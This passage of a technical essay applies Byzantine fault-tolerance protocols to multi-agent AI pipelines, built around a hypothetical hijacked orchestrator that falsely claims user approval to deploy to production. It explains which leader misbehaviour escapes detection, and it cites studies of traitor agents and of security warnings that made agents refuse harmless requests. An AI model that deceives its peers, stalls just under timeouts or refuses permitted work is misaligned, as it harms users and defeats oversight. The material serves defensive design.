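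When a backup's timer runs out, the backup stops working in the current view and sends every replica a signed view-change message for the next one. The message includes the backup's latest checkpoint, a saved state that 2f + 1 replicas have confirmed. For each later request the backup has prepared, the message also includes the leader's signed assignment and the matching prepare messages. A faulty backup can leave a request out of this record, but it can't add one that a quorum never supported.

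The next leader, replica 1, waits until it has three view-change messages, counting its own. Together they form the 2f + 1 certificate for the new view. Replica 1 then decides what to do with each sequence number since the latest checkpoint:

- If a message proves that some replica prepared a request with that number, replica 1 must keep the request. If there are proofs for several requests, it keeps the one from the latest view.
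- If there is no such proof, it fills the gap with an empty request that does nothing.

In the example, at least one of the three messages comes from replica 1 or 2, and both can prove that they prepared A, so A keeps number 12. Replicas 2 and 3 then execute it. Replica 1 keeps a record of its last reply to each client, so it doesn't execute A a second time.

The new leader could also be faulty, so it must send the backups its decisions and the view-change messages they are based on. Each backup repeats the calculation and rejects the new view if its result differs from the leader's. In a revised version of the protocol, which Castro and Liskov describe in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), the backups then move straight to the next leader.

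If the new leader makes no progress within some time T, the replicas replace it too and give its successor 2T. The doubling is necessary because a slow network looks like a faulty leader. If the timeout stayed shorter than the actual delays, the replicas would keep replacing non-faulty leaders. A badly chosen timeout can waste time, but it never makes non-faulty replicas execute different requests, because PBFT relies on timing only for liveness.

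### Why one complaint is not enough

A view change needs view-change messages from at least f + 1 replicas, or two out of four. If one message were enough, a single faulty replica could remove every sound leader. Requiring two ensures that at least one comes from a sound replica. A replica that receives f + 1 of these messages sends its own even if its timer is still running, which helps the sound replicas move to the new view together.

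*Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016) gives two guarantees for replacing a leader. "Coup resistance" means that no sound replica accepts a new leader unless at least one sound replica has complained about the old one. "Eventual succession" means that if more than f sound replicas complain, every sound replica eventually gets a new leader. With f = 1, the leader can be replaced once one sound replica complains, and must eventually be replaced if two do.

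A leader that behaves incorrectly toward only one backup can therefore stay in place. If replica 0 worked properly with replicas 1 and 2 but ignored replica 3, the first three would form a quorum and continue, and replica 3's vote to replace the leader would not be enough. This does little harm in PBFT, since the client still gets correct replies from replicas 1 and 2.

A coordinator that misleads only one participant could do more harm in an AI pipeline, though this is an inference. If a compromised orchestrator gives the coder and the tester their usual orders and misleads only the deployer, the deployer may be the only agent with a reason to complain. It would then need to convince another agent. Two signed orders that name different servers would be enough, because any agent can check them. A claim that an order looks suspicious should carry less weight, because a compromised deployer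 could otherwise use such claims to turn the other agents against a sound orchestrator.

Cachin and colleagues also explain why a simple health check is not enough. A system designed to handle only crashes can check whether the leader is still running, but a Byzantine leader can respond promptly to such checks while doing its real work badly, so the other nodes have to check whether the leader is achieving what the protocol requires.

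The f + 1 rule doesn't protect a sound leader from a faulty client. *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* (Clement, Wong and colleagues, 2009) describes a way to exploit PBFT's substitute for signatures. On 1999 hardware, a signature took 43 milliseconds to compute, so Castro and Liskov replaced most signatures with message authentication codes, which took about 10 microseconds. The client attaches a separate code for each replica, and each replica can check only its own. A faulty client can therefore send a valid code for the leader and invalid ones for the backups. The leader verifies its own code and passes the request on, but the backups can't verify theirs, and the request stalls until their timers run out. In the experiment, one such client caused repeated view changes and reduced PBFT's throughput to zero.

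Clement and colleagues built Aardvark, a system in which clients sign their requests so that all correct replicas agree on whether each one is authentic. Signing the user's request in the same way would add little overhead to an AI pipeline.

### What gets a leader removed

The protocols respond to some kinds of bad leadership and miss others:

| What the leader does | What the backups do |
|---|---|
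| Sends nothing | Replace it when their timers run out |
| Serves other clients but ignores one | Replace it, because in the 2002 version the timer runs until they have executed the oldest waiting request |
| Gives different backups different requests with the same number | Execute at most one of them, and replace the leader if a request stalls |
| Passes on a request with an invalid client signature | Reject the request, and in Aardvark ask for a new leader at once |
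| Misreports earlier work when it takes over | Find the error when they repeat the calculation, and move on to the next leader |
| Works just fast enough to beat the timer | Nothing |
| Promptly sends everyone the same harmful order | Nothing |

A compromised orchestrator that tells every subagent the user has approved production fits the last row. Its instructions arrive on time and agree with each other, so a view change would never start. PBFT's leader has less opportunity to do this kind of harm because it only decides the order of the clients' signed requests, whereas an orchestrator writes its own instructions. Replacing an orchestrator for giving a harmful instruction requires some test of the instruction itself.

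Studies of AI agents suggest that many coordination failures would not set off a timer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted failed runs by cause and found that 1,379 of the 1,702 runs with a coordination failure involved a moderator, supervisor or similar step that chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or made an error worse. *OrchestraBench* (2026), an orchestration benchmark, notes that when an orchestrator sends a task to the wrong agent, the answer often still looks plausible.

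Castro and Liskov knew that a faulty replica might seem to behave properly, so their 2002 version of PBFT restarts every replica periodically, whether or not anyone suspects it. A hardware timer hands control to a small program in read-only memory, which reboots the machine with known good code, and the replica gets new keys. If the leader is due for a restart, it tells the backups, and they change views without waiting for their timers to expire. A pipeline could likewise start a fresh orchestrator after a certain number of jobs, though this couldn't undo what subagents had already done on the old one's orders.

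### Leaders that are slow on purpose

A faulty leader can also keep its role by delaying each request until just before the timeout. Amir, Coan and colleagues (2009) point out in *Prime* that a system under this attack can be too slow to use and still meet the usual definitions of safety and liveness, because it eventually answers.

Clement and colleagues measured the effect by making the leader wait before each pre-prepare message. They compared PBFT, a faster successor called Zyzzyva, and Aardvark, all set up to tolerate one fault. The figures are requests per second:

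| System | No delay | 1 ms | 10 ms | 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 61,710 | 5,041 | 4,853 | 1,097 |
| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 27,776 | 5,029 | crashed |
| Aardvark | 38,667 | 38,542 | 37,340 | 37,903 |

A delay of one millisecond reduced PBFT's throughput by 92%, and the backups did not replace the leader. The same researchers also tested a leader that was unfair to a single client. Under PBFT, the leader ignored each of that client's requests until it had received nine copies. That client completed 1.25 requests per second, while each of the others completed 1,446. Under Aardvark, the client treated unfairly completed 358 requests per second, and each of the others completed 465.

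Aardvark's backups at first expect the leader to send a pre-prepare message at least every 40 milliseconds. After five seconds, they also require at least 90% of the best throughput achieved in the last n views, where n is the number of replicas. They keep raising this requirement until the leader fails to meet it, so even a good leader is eventually replaced. A bad leader has to work almost as fast as a good one to keep its place. The backups also replace a leader that handles two requests from one client while another client's request is waiting.

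These regular changes reduced Aardvark's throughput by about 3%, from 39,771 requests per second to 38,667. A view change between two non-faulty leaders takes roughly as much work as agreeing on one request. Most of the gap between Aardvark and PBFT in the first column of the table comes from the clients' signatures.

A compromised orchestrator could use the same trick, with much longer delays. Suppose an orchestrator normally sends an order every 30 seconds, and the subagents replace it after ten minutes of silence. By waiting almost ten minutes each time, it could stretch a job of 20 orders from ten minutes to more than three hours. A standard like Aardvark's would be harder to set for AI agents, because one library upgrade may take five minutes and another an hour. Comparing an orchestrator's speed with past jobs of the same kind would give a rough standard. However, an attacker who only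 wants to install something on production has no reason to be slow.

### Protocols that rotate the leader

Some later protocols change the leader routinely instead of waiting for complaints. The best known is HotStuff, which Yin, Malkhi and colleagues (2018) designed for blockchains with many more replicas than PBFT was built for. *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022), a survey of such protocols, contrasts PBFT, which keeps a stable leader, with HotStuff, which changes leaders for every decision.

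Rotation is practical only if changing the leader adds little overhead. In PBFT, the new leader has to collect proofs from a quorum and send them all to every backup, so the number of signatures grows with the cube of the number of replicas. HotStuff reduces this to linear growth by combining a quorum's votes into one short certificate. The new leader then builds on the most recent of the certificates it receives from a quorum.

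This simpler handover requires a third round of voting. In HotStuff's second round, the replicas confirm that a quorum supported the proposal in the first. A replica that votes in the third round "locks" on the proposal and rejects any conflicting one, unless the leader shows it a certificate from a later view than its lock. The extra round guarantees that whenever a sound replica is locked, at least f + 1 sound replicas hold the certificate that justifies the lock. A new leader that hears from a quorum will therefore receive the certificate from at least one of them. Yin and colleagues show that with only two rounds, a lock whose certificate is held by a single replica could block progress repeatedly.

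The chained version of HotStuff gives every proposal its own view. The votes on one proposal go to the leader of the next view, which adds its own proposal on top, so one round of voting advances several proposals. If a leader produces nothing, the replicas move on after a timeout that doubles with each failure. *Making Byzantine Consensus Live (Extended Version)* (2020) proves that replicas that take turns as leader reach a sound one after at most f view changes, provided the timeouts can keep growing. *OrbitBFT* (2026), a protocol for satellite networks, still chooses its leaders by the same simple rule as PBFT.

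Rotation limits how long a slow leader can cause delays, but it doesn't remove the incentive to be slow. According to *HotStuff-1* (2024), a blockchain leader may wait until the end of its turn to choose the transactions with the highest fees. The paper's remedy is to let each leader make several proposals per turn, which in one example reduces the typical wait from four seconds to one. *Banyan* (2023) adds that some leaders are slow without being dishonest, and that it is hard to blame them for it.

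Whether rotating leaders is better than keeping a good one depends on the size of the group. *BFTBrain* (Wu, Loo and colleagues, 2024) compared how six protocols performed when leaders delayed their proposals. With 13 replicas and a delay of 20 milliseconds, HotStuff-2, which rotates its leaders, was about 45% faster than the next best protocol. With four replicas and the same delay, Prime was 72% faster than its nearest rival. Prime compares the leader's response time with what the network should allow, replaces a slow leader, and then keeps a good one. Under HotStuff-2, slow replicas kept getting another turn as leader, and those turns come around more often in a small group.

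An AI pipeline usually has closer to four nodes than 13, which favours keeping an orchestrator that works well. Each new orchestrator would also have to learn the job's context. Rotation would let a compromised agent issue fewer orders, but one order would be enough to do damage if the agent's turn came while the deployer was waiting for instructions.

### Agent systems that replace their leaders

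Some systems of language-model agents already replace their leaders. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes two that are meant to withstand malicious agents as well as crashes. In one, a leader that fails to win a majority of votes within a set number of rounds is replaced. The other, Trusted MultiLLMN, follows HotStuff, changing leaders every round and requiring a two-thirds quorum for each decision. According to the paper, attackers can still do a lot of damage by targeting the current leader.

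In both systems, the agents vote on a common answer, so they can reject a bad one even if it arrives promptly. A timer doesn't provide that protection. The subagents in the upgrade pipeline would have to know what the user wanted before they could vote on an order in the same way.

A lost vote is also weak evidence against a leader when the voters are language models, because sound models may disagree. Cachin and colleagues address a similar problem with Sieve, a protocol for programs that occasionally produce different results on different replicas. The leader collects 2f + 1 signed results. If no f + 1 of them match, it can drop the request and publish the signed results to show why. The other replicas then don't count the dropped request against it. Sieve assumes that most results match, so agents would have to vote on the fields of a form.

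Other designs deal with agents that work badly without having crashed or become malicious. *MeshHeal* (2026) has agents in a decentralised network review one another's output to find members whose work has become persistently worse. It notes that some earlier systems send fewer tasks to agents with a poor record, but that this can't rescue the task in progress. Once the others stop using an agent, they also get no new evidence about whether it has recovered. Similar reviews could produce complaints against an orchestrator, but only if the reviewers have enough information to judge its orders.

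*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that designers specify which agent has authority over each kind of decision and what happens when an agent doesn't respond, returns malformed output or persistently disagrees. They could also specify rules for replacing the orchestrator, as long as something other than the orchestrator enforces them.

### What the upgrade pipeline would need

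PBFT's backups can replace their leader because they have five things that subagents usually lack. The last column below is an inference about the smallest change that would supply each one:

| What PBFT relies on | The upgrade pipeline as it stands | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| The backups hold the client's request | Only the orchestrator has it | The user sends the signed request to every agent |
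| All replicas keep a common log | Each subagent knows only its own orders | Every order goes into a log that each agent copies, and takes effect only after a quorum confirms it |
| The backups can contact one another | All messages go through the orchestrator | Direct links between the coder, the tester and the deployer |
| Everyone knows who leads next | There is no successor | A fixed list of successors |
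| The client accepts replies from any replica | The user hears only from the orchestrator | Every agent can report to the user, who accepts a report once two agents have sent the same one |

*Token Coherence* (2026) reports that in the common agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, whenever an agent changes a shared document, the orchestrator puts the full new version into the next prompt of every agent that might need it. Each copy passes through the orchestrator, which could alter it, so sharing documents this way does not give the agents the shared log.

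PBFT can use a fixed list of successors because its replicas all do the same job, so any of them can lead. A coder agent can't simply take over as orchestrator, but the ordinary program that runs the coder could start another model with the orchestrator's instructions. The four programs that run the orchestrator, coder, tester and deployer could then act as PBFT's four replicas. They would exchange the signed messages, count the votes and keep the timers, so no language model would have to follow the protocol. To tolerate one compromised program, they should run on separate machines with separate passwords.

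Suppose the pipeline has all five changes, and the orchestrator orders the deployer to install the upgrade on production. The deployer's program compares the order with the user's signed request, which names the test server, and rejects the order. It then sends both documents to the programs that run the coder and the tester. Those programs can check the signatures and detect the mismatch, so all three programs complain, one more than the f + 1 required. The next program on the list collects three view-change messages and starts a new orchestrator.

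The new orchestrator should receive the user's request and the agreed log, but not the old orchestrator's notes or conversation, which may contain the planted instructions. The log shows that the coder has adapted the program and the tester has run the tests, so the new orchestrator doesn't need to order either step again. The subagents must reject late orders from the old orchestrator. PBFT puts a view number in every message for this purpose, and a pipeline could put one in every order. If the old orchestrator holds passwords for the test server or production, somebody has to revoke them, because replacing the orchestrator doesn't.

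Replacing the leader also can't undo an action already taken, so the deployer should wait for the quorum before it installs anything. PBFT optionally lets replicas execute a request before the commit phase finishes and return to a saved state if a view change cancels the request. Returning to a saved state can undo changes to a file system, but it can't recall emails that an installation has sent to customers.

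The new orchestrator may look up the same library, read the same web page and give the same bad order. The deployer would refuse again, and the programs would try every orchestrator on the list without finishing the job. PBFT's guarantee of progress doesn't cover this case, because more than f leaders fail. The pipeline therefore needs a limit on replacements. With f = 1, two failed orchestrators in a row suggest a shared cause, and the programs should then stop the job and alert the user.

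## Checking that an agreed order is legitimate

When the replacement orchestrator repeated the old one's bad order, the deployer could refuse it only because its program compared the order with the user's signed request. That comparison is not part of the agreement protocol, which guarantees that all sound nodes use the same value but not that the value is a good one. Without the comparison, the pipeline's four programs would have agreed on the installation and carried it out.

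### What agreement leaves open

Lamport and colleagues accept this limit for faulty input devices, but they offer a modest guarantee for a working device whose value changes while the processors are reading it. If the processors take the median of their readings, the result lies within the range of values the device supplied, so the median is meaningless if those values are.

Castro and Liskov describe two ways in which the replicas of a service can agree on something bad. The first starts with a faulty client, which can write garbage to a shared file. PBFT then ensures that every sound replica stores the same garbage. Their remedy is access control, in which the service authenticates each client and rejects requests that the client has no right to make. If an administrator revokes a right, the protocol applies the change consistently across replicas, so the client can't exploit one that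 is out of date. A faulty client also can't break a rule about the data, such as "no account balance falls below zero", if every operation preserves that rule.

In the upgrade pipeline, the production server could refuse any installation from a job whose permission covers only the test server, whatever the orchestrator had told the deployer. This is an inference, and the check works only if somebody other than the orchestrator sets the permission. The check also wouldn't stop the orchestrator from putting a broken version of the library on the test server, because access control limits only where a client can write.

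The second way starts with the leader. When a client changes a file, the file system records the time of the change. If each replica read its own clock, their copies would differ, so the leader chooses a time and attaches it to the request. PBFT's voting stops the leader from giving different replicas different times, but a faulty leader can give them all the same wrong one. Castro and Liskov therefore require each replica to check the value itself, deterministically and using only the state of the service, so that all replicas reach the same result.

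Such a check can be weak. In Castro and Liskov's own file system, the replicas accept the leader's time unless it is too early, in which case they use a time just after the latest one they have recorded. This keeps the times from running backwards, but the replicas can't tell from their records whether a time is too late. A faulty leader could therefore date a file 2099, and every later change would then get an even later date.

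For services that need a better value, the leader collects 2f + 1 proposals from the backups, and the replicas apply a fixed rule, such as taking the median. At most f of the proposals are false, so the median can't fall outside the range of the correct ones. With f = 1 and proposals of 12:00, 12:01 and the year 2099, the replicas would choose 12:01. This works because every backup has its own clock. The subagents have no comparable source for what the user wants unless the signed request reaches them.

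### External validity

*Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols* (Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues, 2001) turned this kind of check into a general condition. The standard definition of agreement guarantees a particular result only if all sound nodes propose the same value. Nodes that can propose any of thousands of orders will rarely all propose the same one, and when they differed, earlier protocols could settle on an illegal value.

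External validity requires the chosen value v to pass a test Q, which the application supplies and every node can run:

Q(v, π) = true

Here π is a proof that the proposer attaches, typically a digital signature. The protocol delivers the proof along with the value, so a node that had not seen the proof before can still check it. In the upgrade pipeline, v could be "install version 4.2 on the test server" and π the user's signed request. Q would be a program that verifies the signature and compares the fields of v with those of the request. Anyone who proposed installing on the production server would need a signed request that named that server.

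In the basic protocol of Cachin and colleagues, each node broadcasts its proposal and proof, then waits for valid proposals from n − f nodes. The nodes then go through the proposers in a fixed order, vote on whether each has broadcast a valid proposal, and adopt the first one that passes. This rules out invalid proposals, but the nodes can still adopt a valid proposal from a corrupted node. For example, if the user's request allows either of two versions of the library, a compromised node that comes first in the order could choose the older version, which has a known security hole. A stricter Q would prevent this by requiring the newer version. The paper also mentions protocols that always choose a preferred value when it is valid, so a pipeline could be set up to prefer the test server.

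*Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) describes a later refinement by Abraham, Malkhi and Spiegelman, which limits the probability that the chosen value came from a faulty node. This limit is more useful to a system that makes thousands of small decisions than to a deployer about to make one large decision.

External validity has become the usual condition for blockchains. A blockchain's nodes can't produce a valid transaction on their own, so they can't meet this condition by always choosing the same valid value without consulting one another. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) points out that this shortcut makes the condition look trivial in theory. *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (2022) treats the clients' right to sign transactions as the validity check. The user's signature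 would have the same effect in the pipeline, since no number of agents could create a valid production order without it. The 2022 paper also mentions a weaker test, based only on whether an input "makes sense". A compromised orchestrator could easily pass that test with "install version 4.2 on production", which is a sensible order.

Adding the check to an existing protocol takes little work. According to *Quick Order Fairness* (2021), PBFT and other protocols that rely on the network eventually delivering messages on time gain external validity if each node tests every proposed value. In the pipeline, each of the four programs would run Q before voting for an order.

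### Why every node must get the same answer

Cachin and colleagues, whose 2016 paper introduced Sieve, also require that any two sound nodes that have received the same sequence of messages get the same result from the test. This rules out tests whose results depend on when or where they run.

Suppose the user sets a spending limit of $100, and the orchestrator orders a purchase for $20. One program runs the check when the job has spent $70 and accepts the order. Another runs it a moment later, after another purchase has brought the total to $90, and rejects it. To avoid this, both should count only the spending that the shared log records before the order. They should also compare an approval's expiry date with a time in the log rather than with their own clocks.

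Nodes may still disagree in practice about whether a value is valid, so the 2016 paper defines a weaker condition that requires at least one sound node to have found the value valid. This gives little protection if a language model judges validity, because the same model may accept an order on one run and reject it on the next, and one mistaken acceptance by a sound node would satisfy the condition.

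### When sound agents produce different results

PBFT needs non-faulty replicas to produce identical results, which language models rarely do. Sieve copes with occasional differences by having the replicas execute each request provisionally before they agree on it. Each replica sends the leader a signed hash of its result. If fewer than f + 1 of 2f + 1 results match, the replicas drop the request and return to their earlier state. If they confirm a result, any replica that got a different one replaces its own with the confirmed one.

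Suppose the pipeline has four copies of the orchestrator, with f = 1, and each drafts an order for the deployer. Cachin and colleagues say that Sieve would not work for probabilistic programs. It would drop almost every free-text order, because changing one word changes the hash. The copies would have to hash only the fields of a form, which also avoids scoring how similar two free-text orders are. They should only draft the order at this stage, so that there is nothing to undo if Sieve drops it.

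Even with a form, sound copies can disagree about what a request means. Suppose the user asks for an upgrade on "the main server", which could mean the test server or the production server. One sound copy chooses test, another chooses production, and the compromised copy also chooses production. Two of the three results match, so Sieve confirms production. The rule guarantees only that at least one sound copy produced the confirmed result, so a compromised copy can decide between two readings of an ambiguous request. For production, the deployer could require matching orders from three of four copies and ask the user if fewer match.

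Cachin and colleagues also describe a design for programs whose results vary more. The leader makes all the arbitrary choices and sends evidence with its result. The other replicas verify the result before accepting it, either by repeating the computation with the leader's choices or by checking only the outcome. The developer has to know where the choices arise and change the program to record them. Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain platform that had included an implementation of Sieve, moved to a design of this type in 2016.

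This second design seems to fit language-model agents better, though that is an inference. A tester can test one coder's program without writing its own, and it doesn't matter that another coder would have written different code. But the evidence has to include something the orchestrator didn't write, such as the user's signed request. If it included only the orchestrator's inputs and random choices, replaying a hijacked orchestrator would reproduce its bad order.

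### Orders that a program can check

Most orders raise several questions at once, and a program can answer some of them. For the upgrade pipeline, they might divide as follows:

| Question | What the deployer's program compares | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user name this server? | The order and the signed request | Whether the user named the right one |
| Are the changed files in scope? | The list of changed files and the folders named in the request | Whether the changes do any harm |
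| Is the purchase within the limit? | The price plus earlier spending in the log, and the user's limit | Whether it is worth the money |
| Did the user approve production? | The signature, job number, version and expiry date | Whether the user understood the risk |
| Do the tests pass? | The test program's exit code and the expected value | Whether the tests cover the part that is broken |

The program has to get this information from somewhere other than the orchestrator. For example, the list of changed files should come from the system that stores the code.

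With these checks in place, the deployer no longer needs to know whether its orchestrator is compromised. The orchestrator can still choose badly among the orders the user has allowed, but it can't go beyond them. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write more generally that tasks with easily verified results allow "trustless" delegation, while tasks such as open-ended research need either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

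Checking orders one at a time can still miss harm. Chu warns that an attack may combine actions that are each authorised. An orchestrator might order the customer database copied to the test server, and later order access to that server for an outside contractor. Both orders could pass their checks, although together they expose the customers' data. A program that reads the whole log could catch this, but only if somebody had written a rule against that combination.

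### Orders that need judgement

No program can check whether a plan serves the user, so the obvious substitute is to have several AI agents vote on it. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) explains how such a vote can fail even when every agent follows the protocol. In the paper's example, an operator proposes to give a service account write access to a production system. Several AI validators examine the same evidence, follow the voting rules and approve the change, even though it crosses a boundary meant to keep two parts of the system separate.

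He and Yu prove that no voting rule can guarantee by itself that an accepted change is valid. Any set of signed votes that the rule accepts could occur both when the change is valid and when it is not, and a rule that sees only the votes must accept the change in both cases. A guarantee therefore needs something beyond the votes, such as a deterministic test, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a limit on how many sound validators will approve the same bad order.

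That limit, which they call e, is the only one of the four that relies on the validators' own judgement. If f validators are Byzantine and at most e sound ones wrongly approve a bad order, the number of votes needed for approval, q, must satisfy

q > f + e

Good orders also have to pass. If up to u sound validators may fail to approve a good order, and the Byzantine ones withhold their votes, then

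q ≤ n − f − u

Preventing two conflicting approvals also requires 2q − n > f. With four validators, f = 1 and q = 3, the group can tolerate one sound validator approving a bad order, but not two, and it can't tolerate any sound validator rejecting a good one. To tolerate two such approvals and one such rejection (e = 2, u = 1), the group needs six validators and four votes.

More validators don't help if they all believe the same lie. When every sound validator believes a false claim of approval, e equals n − f, so q would have to be greater than n. He and Yu suggest estimating e and u from tasks with known answers, and re-estimating them whenever a model changes. They caution that an average over ordinary tasks may not hold if an attacker chooses the task.

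Experiments on factual questions also suggest that voting is a poor substitute for a test. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. They contrast this with mathematics and code, where a program can filter out wrong answers. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some models confidently agree on false claims when they talk to one another, though it tested only small models.

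A model's judgement is still useful for raising an alarm. In management research, a subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions they carry out without question. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term, and want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in context, then challenge the sender or ask a person to verify it. A compromised orchestrator would answer a challenge with another lie, so the deployer needs a way to reach the user. It would be safest to let the deployer's model stop an order that the program has passed, but never approve one that the program has rejected. The model's mistakes could then delay an order without authorising anything the user has ruled out.

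People can't review everything either. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one expert can oversee without tiring and making mistakes. They also separate tasks that are easy to undo, such as drafting an email, from those that are not, such as sending it or deleting a database. This suggests rationing the user's attention by reversibility. When no program can judge an order, the pipeline can carry it out if it is reversible and show the user the result afterwards, but it should hold an irreversible order until a person has looked at it.

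Designers can also reduce the number of orders that need judgement. *DelegateEval* (2026) describes "contract-first decomposition", a method from *Intelligent AI Delegation* that keeps splitting a task until a test, a proof or some other reliable method can show that each part is complete. An order to "make the online shop better" is too vague for a program to check, so it might be broken down into criteria such as pages loading within two seconds on the test server, the existing tests passing, and changes being limited to files in the shop's own folder. The user should sign these criteria before work starts, because a hijacked orchestrator could otherwise write criteria that suit its own orders. The user also has to look at the result, since a coder could meet the two-second target by removing all the product photos.

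## Tests of whether language-model agents reach agreement

In the pipeline designs so far, ordinary programs exchange the signed messages and count the votes. Some agent systems instead let the models talk until they agree. Researchers have begun to test how well that works, mostly with simple games in which a group has to settle on one value.

### A game about a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, used a game that makes agreement about as easy as it can be. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group must settle on a single number. No agent gains anything if a particular number wins. Each round has three steps:

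1. Every agent proposes a number and gives a short reason.
2. The simulator delivers all the proposals to all the agents.
3. Each agent votes to stop or to continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

A run counts as valid agreement only if all the honest agents hold the same number at the end and one of them started with it. The agents were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In 600 runs without any traitors, the groups reached valid agreement less than half the time:

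| Runs without traitors | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |

A very short program would have won every one of these games by having each agent propose the smallest number from the first round. All agents have seen the same list of numbers by then, so they would agree in the second round. Instead of such a rule, the prompt contained instructions to look at what most agents were proposing and to propose a value that would help the group agree. But when the starting numbers are random, there is usually no majority, so each agent has to guess what the others will propose next.

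Berdoz and colleagues then put one to four traitors in a group with eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The traitors' prompt told them to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Even one traitor made the rate of valid agreement collapse. The groups mostly ran out of time, which is a failure of liveness, and seldom settled on a bad number, which is a failure of safety.

The theory allows for up to three traitors among 11 agents, since tolerating f = 3 traitors takes at least 3f + 1 = 10 agents. The traitors were also weaker than the theory assumes, because they could not send different messages to different agents.

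The stopping rule explains some of the stalling. Traitors count towards the total, so if they never vote to stop, a group with one traitor needs six of the eight honest votes, and a group with three needs all eight. A classical protocol would need just as large a quorum, but its honest nodes run a program, so they all vote when they should. The prompt may also have confused the agents, because one line required all agents to propose the same number to win, while another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the first line would wait for a traitor who was never going to agree.

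For the upgrade pipeline, stalling is safer than agreeing on a bad order, but an attacker who only wants to stop the work may need to control just one agent.

### The price of suspicion

In runs without traitors, Berdoz and colleagues tested two versions of the prompt, one of which warned that the network might contain malicious agents. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it, and took about twice as long with the warning. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that merely warning agents about adversaries can harm liveness.

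The paper describes the second version as leaving out any mention of malicious agents, but the prompt in its appendix states that there are none and adds "trust them!" The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and some of the 16-point gap may come from the reassurance, which the operator of a real pipeline could not honestly give.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four agents play a stag hunt, a game in which each player earns 10 points if all four hunt the stag. A player who hunts a hare instead always earns 3, and a player who hunts the stag without everyone else earns nothing. Before choosing, each agent sent the others one word. When each agent could see only its two neighbours' words and was told so in the prompt, all four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds. When the same limit applied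 but the prompt didn't mention it, all four hunted the stag in every round.

The second prompt also left out the number of players, so here too the prompts differed in more than one way. Even when the agents could see every message, the shorter prompt raised cooperation from 70% to 100%. Still, the agents that cooperated perfectly were missing a third of the messages, so missing information can't explain the collapse. El Mir and colleagues suspect that mentioning the limit made agents worry about what the unseen players intended.

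Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured both the benefit and the cost of suspicion. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, using OpenAI models that are now more than two years old, and sent one agent a malicious instruction. In a separate test, they gave agents unusual but harmless requests. They compared general safety instructions with false memories of having handled a malicious request safely:

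| Defence | Runs that withstood the attack | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Memory of refusing a malicious request | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing one and warning the others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The general instruction made agents refuse many requests that they should have accepted. The memories gave similar protection without measurably increasing these refusals, perhaps because an example shows an agent what to refuse. Current models may respond differently to both the instruction and the memories.

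Failing to warn agents about attackers can also cause errors. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes a simulated game in which agents defend a perimeter against intruders. It reports that, without a warning about disguises, both a cheap model and a near-frontier one mistook disguised intruders for birds.

These results suggest that a subagent should get a specific test instead of a general warning, though this is an inference. Warning the deployer that its orchestrator may be compromised doesn't help it distinguish a false approval from a real one, so the warning can only make it more reluctant to act on either. Requiring the user's signature lets it distinguish them.

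### Filters that discard extreme values

In classical control theory, a simple defence for groups that must agree on a number is for each agent to ignore the most extreme values it receives. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether this helps language models.

With f as the largest number of traitors, each agent sorts the numbers it has, discards the f lowest and the f highest, and works out its next number from the rest. Suppose there are seven agents, two of them traitors, and the honest agents hold 18, 21, 22, 24 and 30. If the traitors send 1 and 49, an honest agent does the following:

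1. It sorts all seven numbers: 1, 18, 21, 22, 24, 30, 49.
2. It discards the two lowest and the two highest, which leaves 21, 22 and 24.
3. It takes the average, rounds it, and moves to 22.

If all the honest agents receive the same seven numbers, they all move to 22 and agree at once. Traitors who can equivocate might send different numbers to different agents:

| Numbers from the traitors | What remains after filtering | Next number | Next number without the filter |
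|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 49 | 21, 22, 24 | 22 | 24 |
| 1 and 1 | 18, 21, 22 | 20 | 17 |
| 49 and 49 | 22, 24, 30 | 25 | 30 |

The honest agents started up to 12 apart. With the filter, they are now at most 5 apart, and further rounds bring them closer. Without it, the traitors could have driven them 13 apart, which is further than they started.

Any number left after the filter lies within the range of the honest numbers, as the median of the replicas' clock times does. The filter discards two numbers at each end, so a number outside that range could remain only if three traitors sent numbers beyond the same end, and there are only two traitors.

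Anand and Pappas used ordinary code to filter the numbers, then had the model look at the remaining ones and propose its next number. They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small 3-billion-parameter model, and told the traitors to push towards high or low numbers. The agents exchanged numbers without reasons and saw only the previous round. A run succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number after a fixed number of rounds, even if none of them had started with it.

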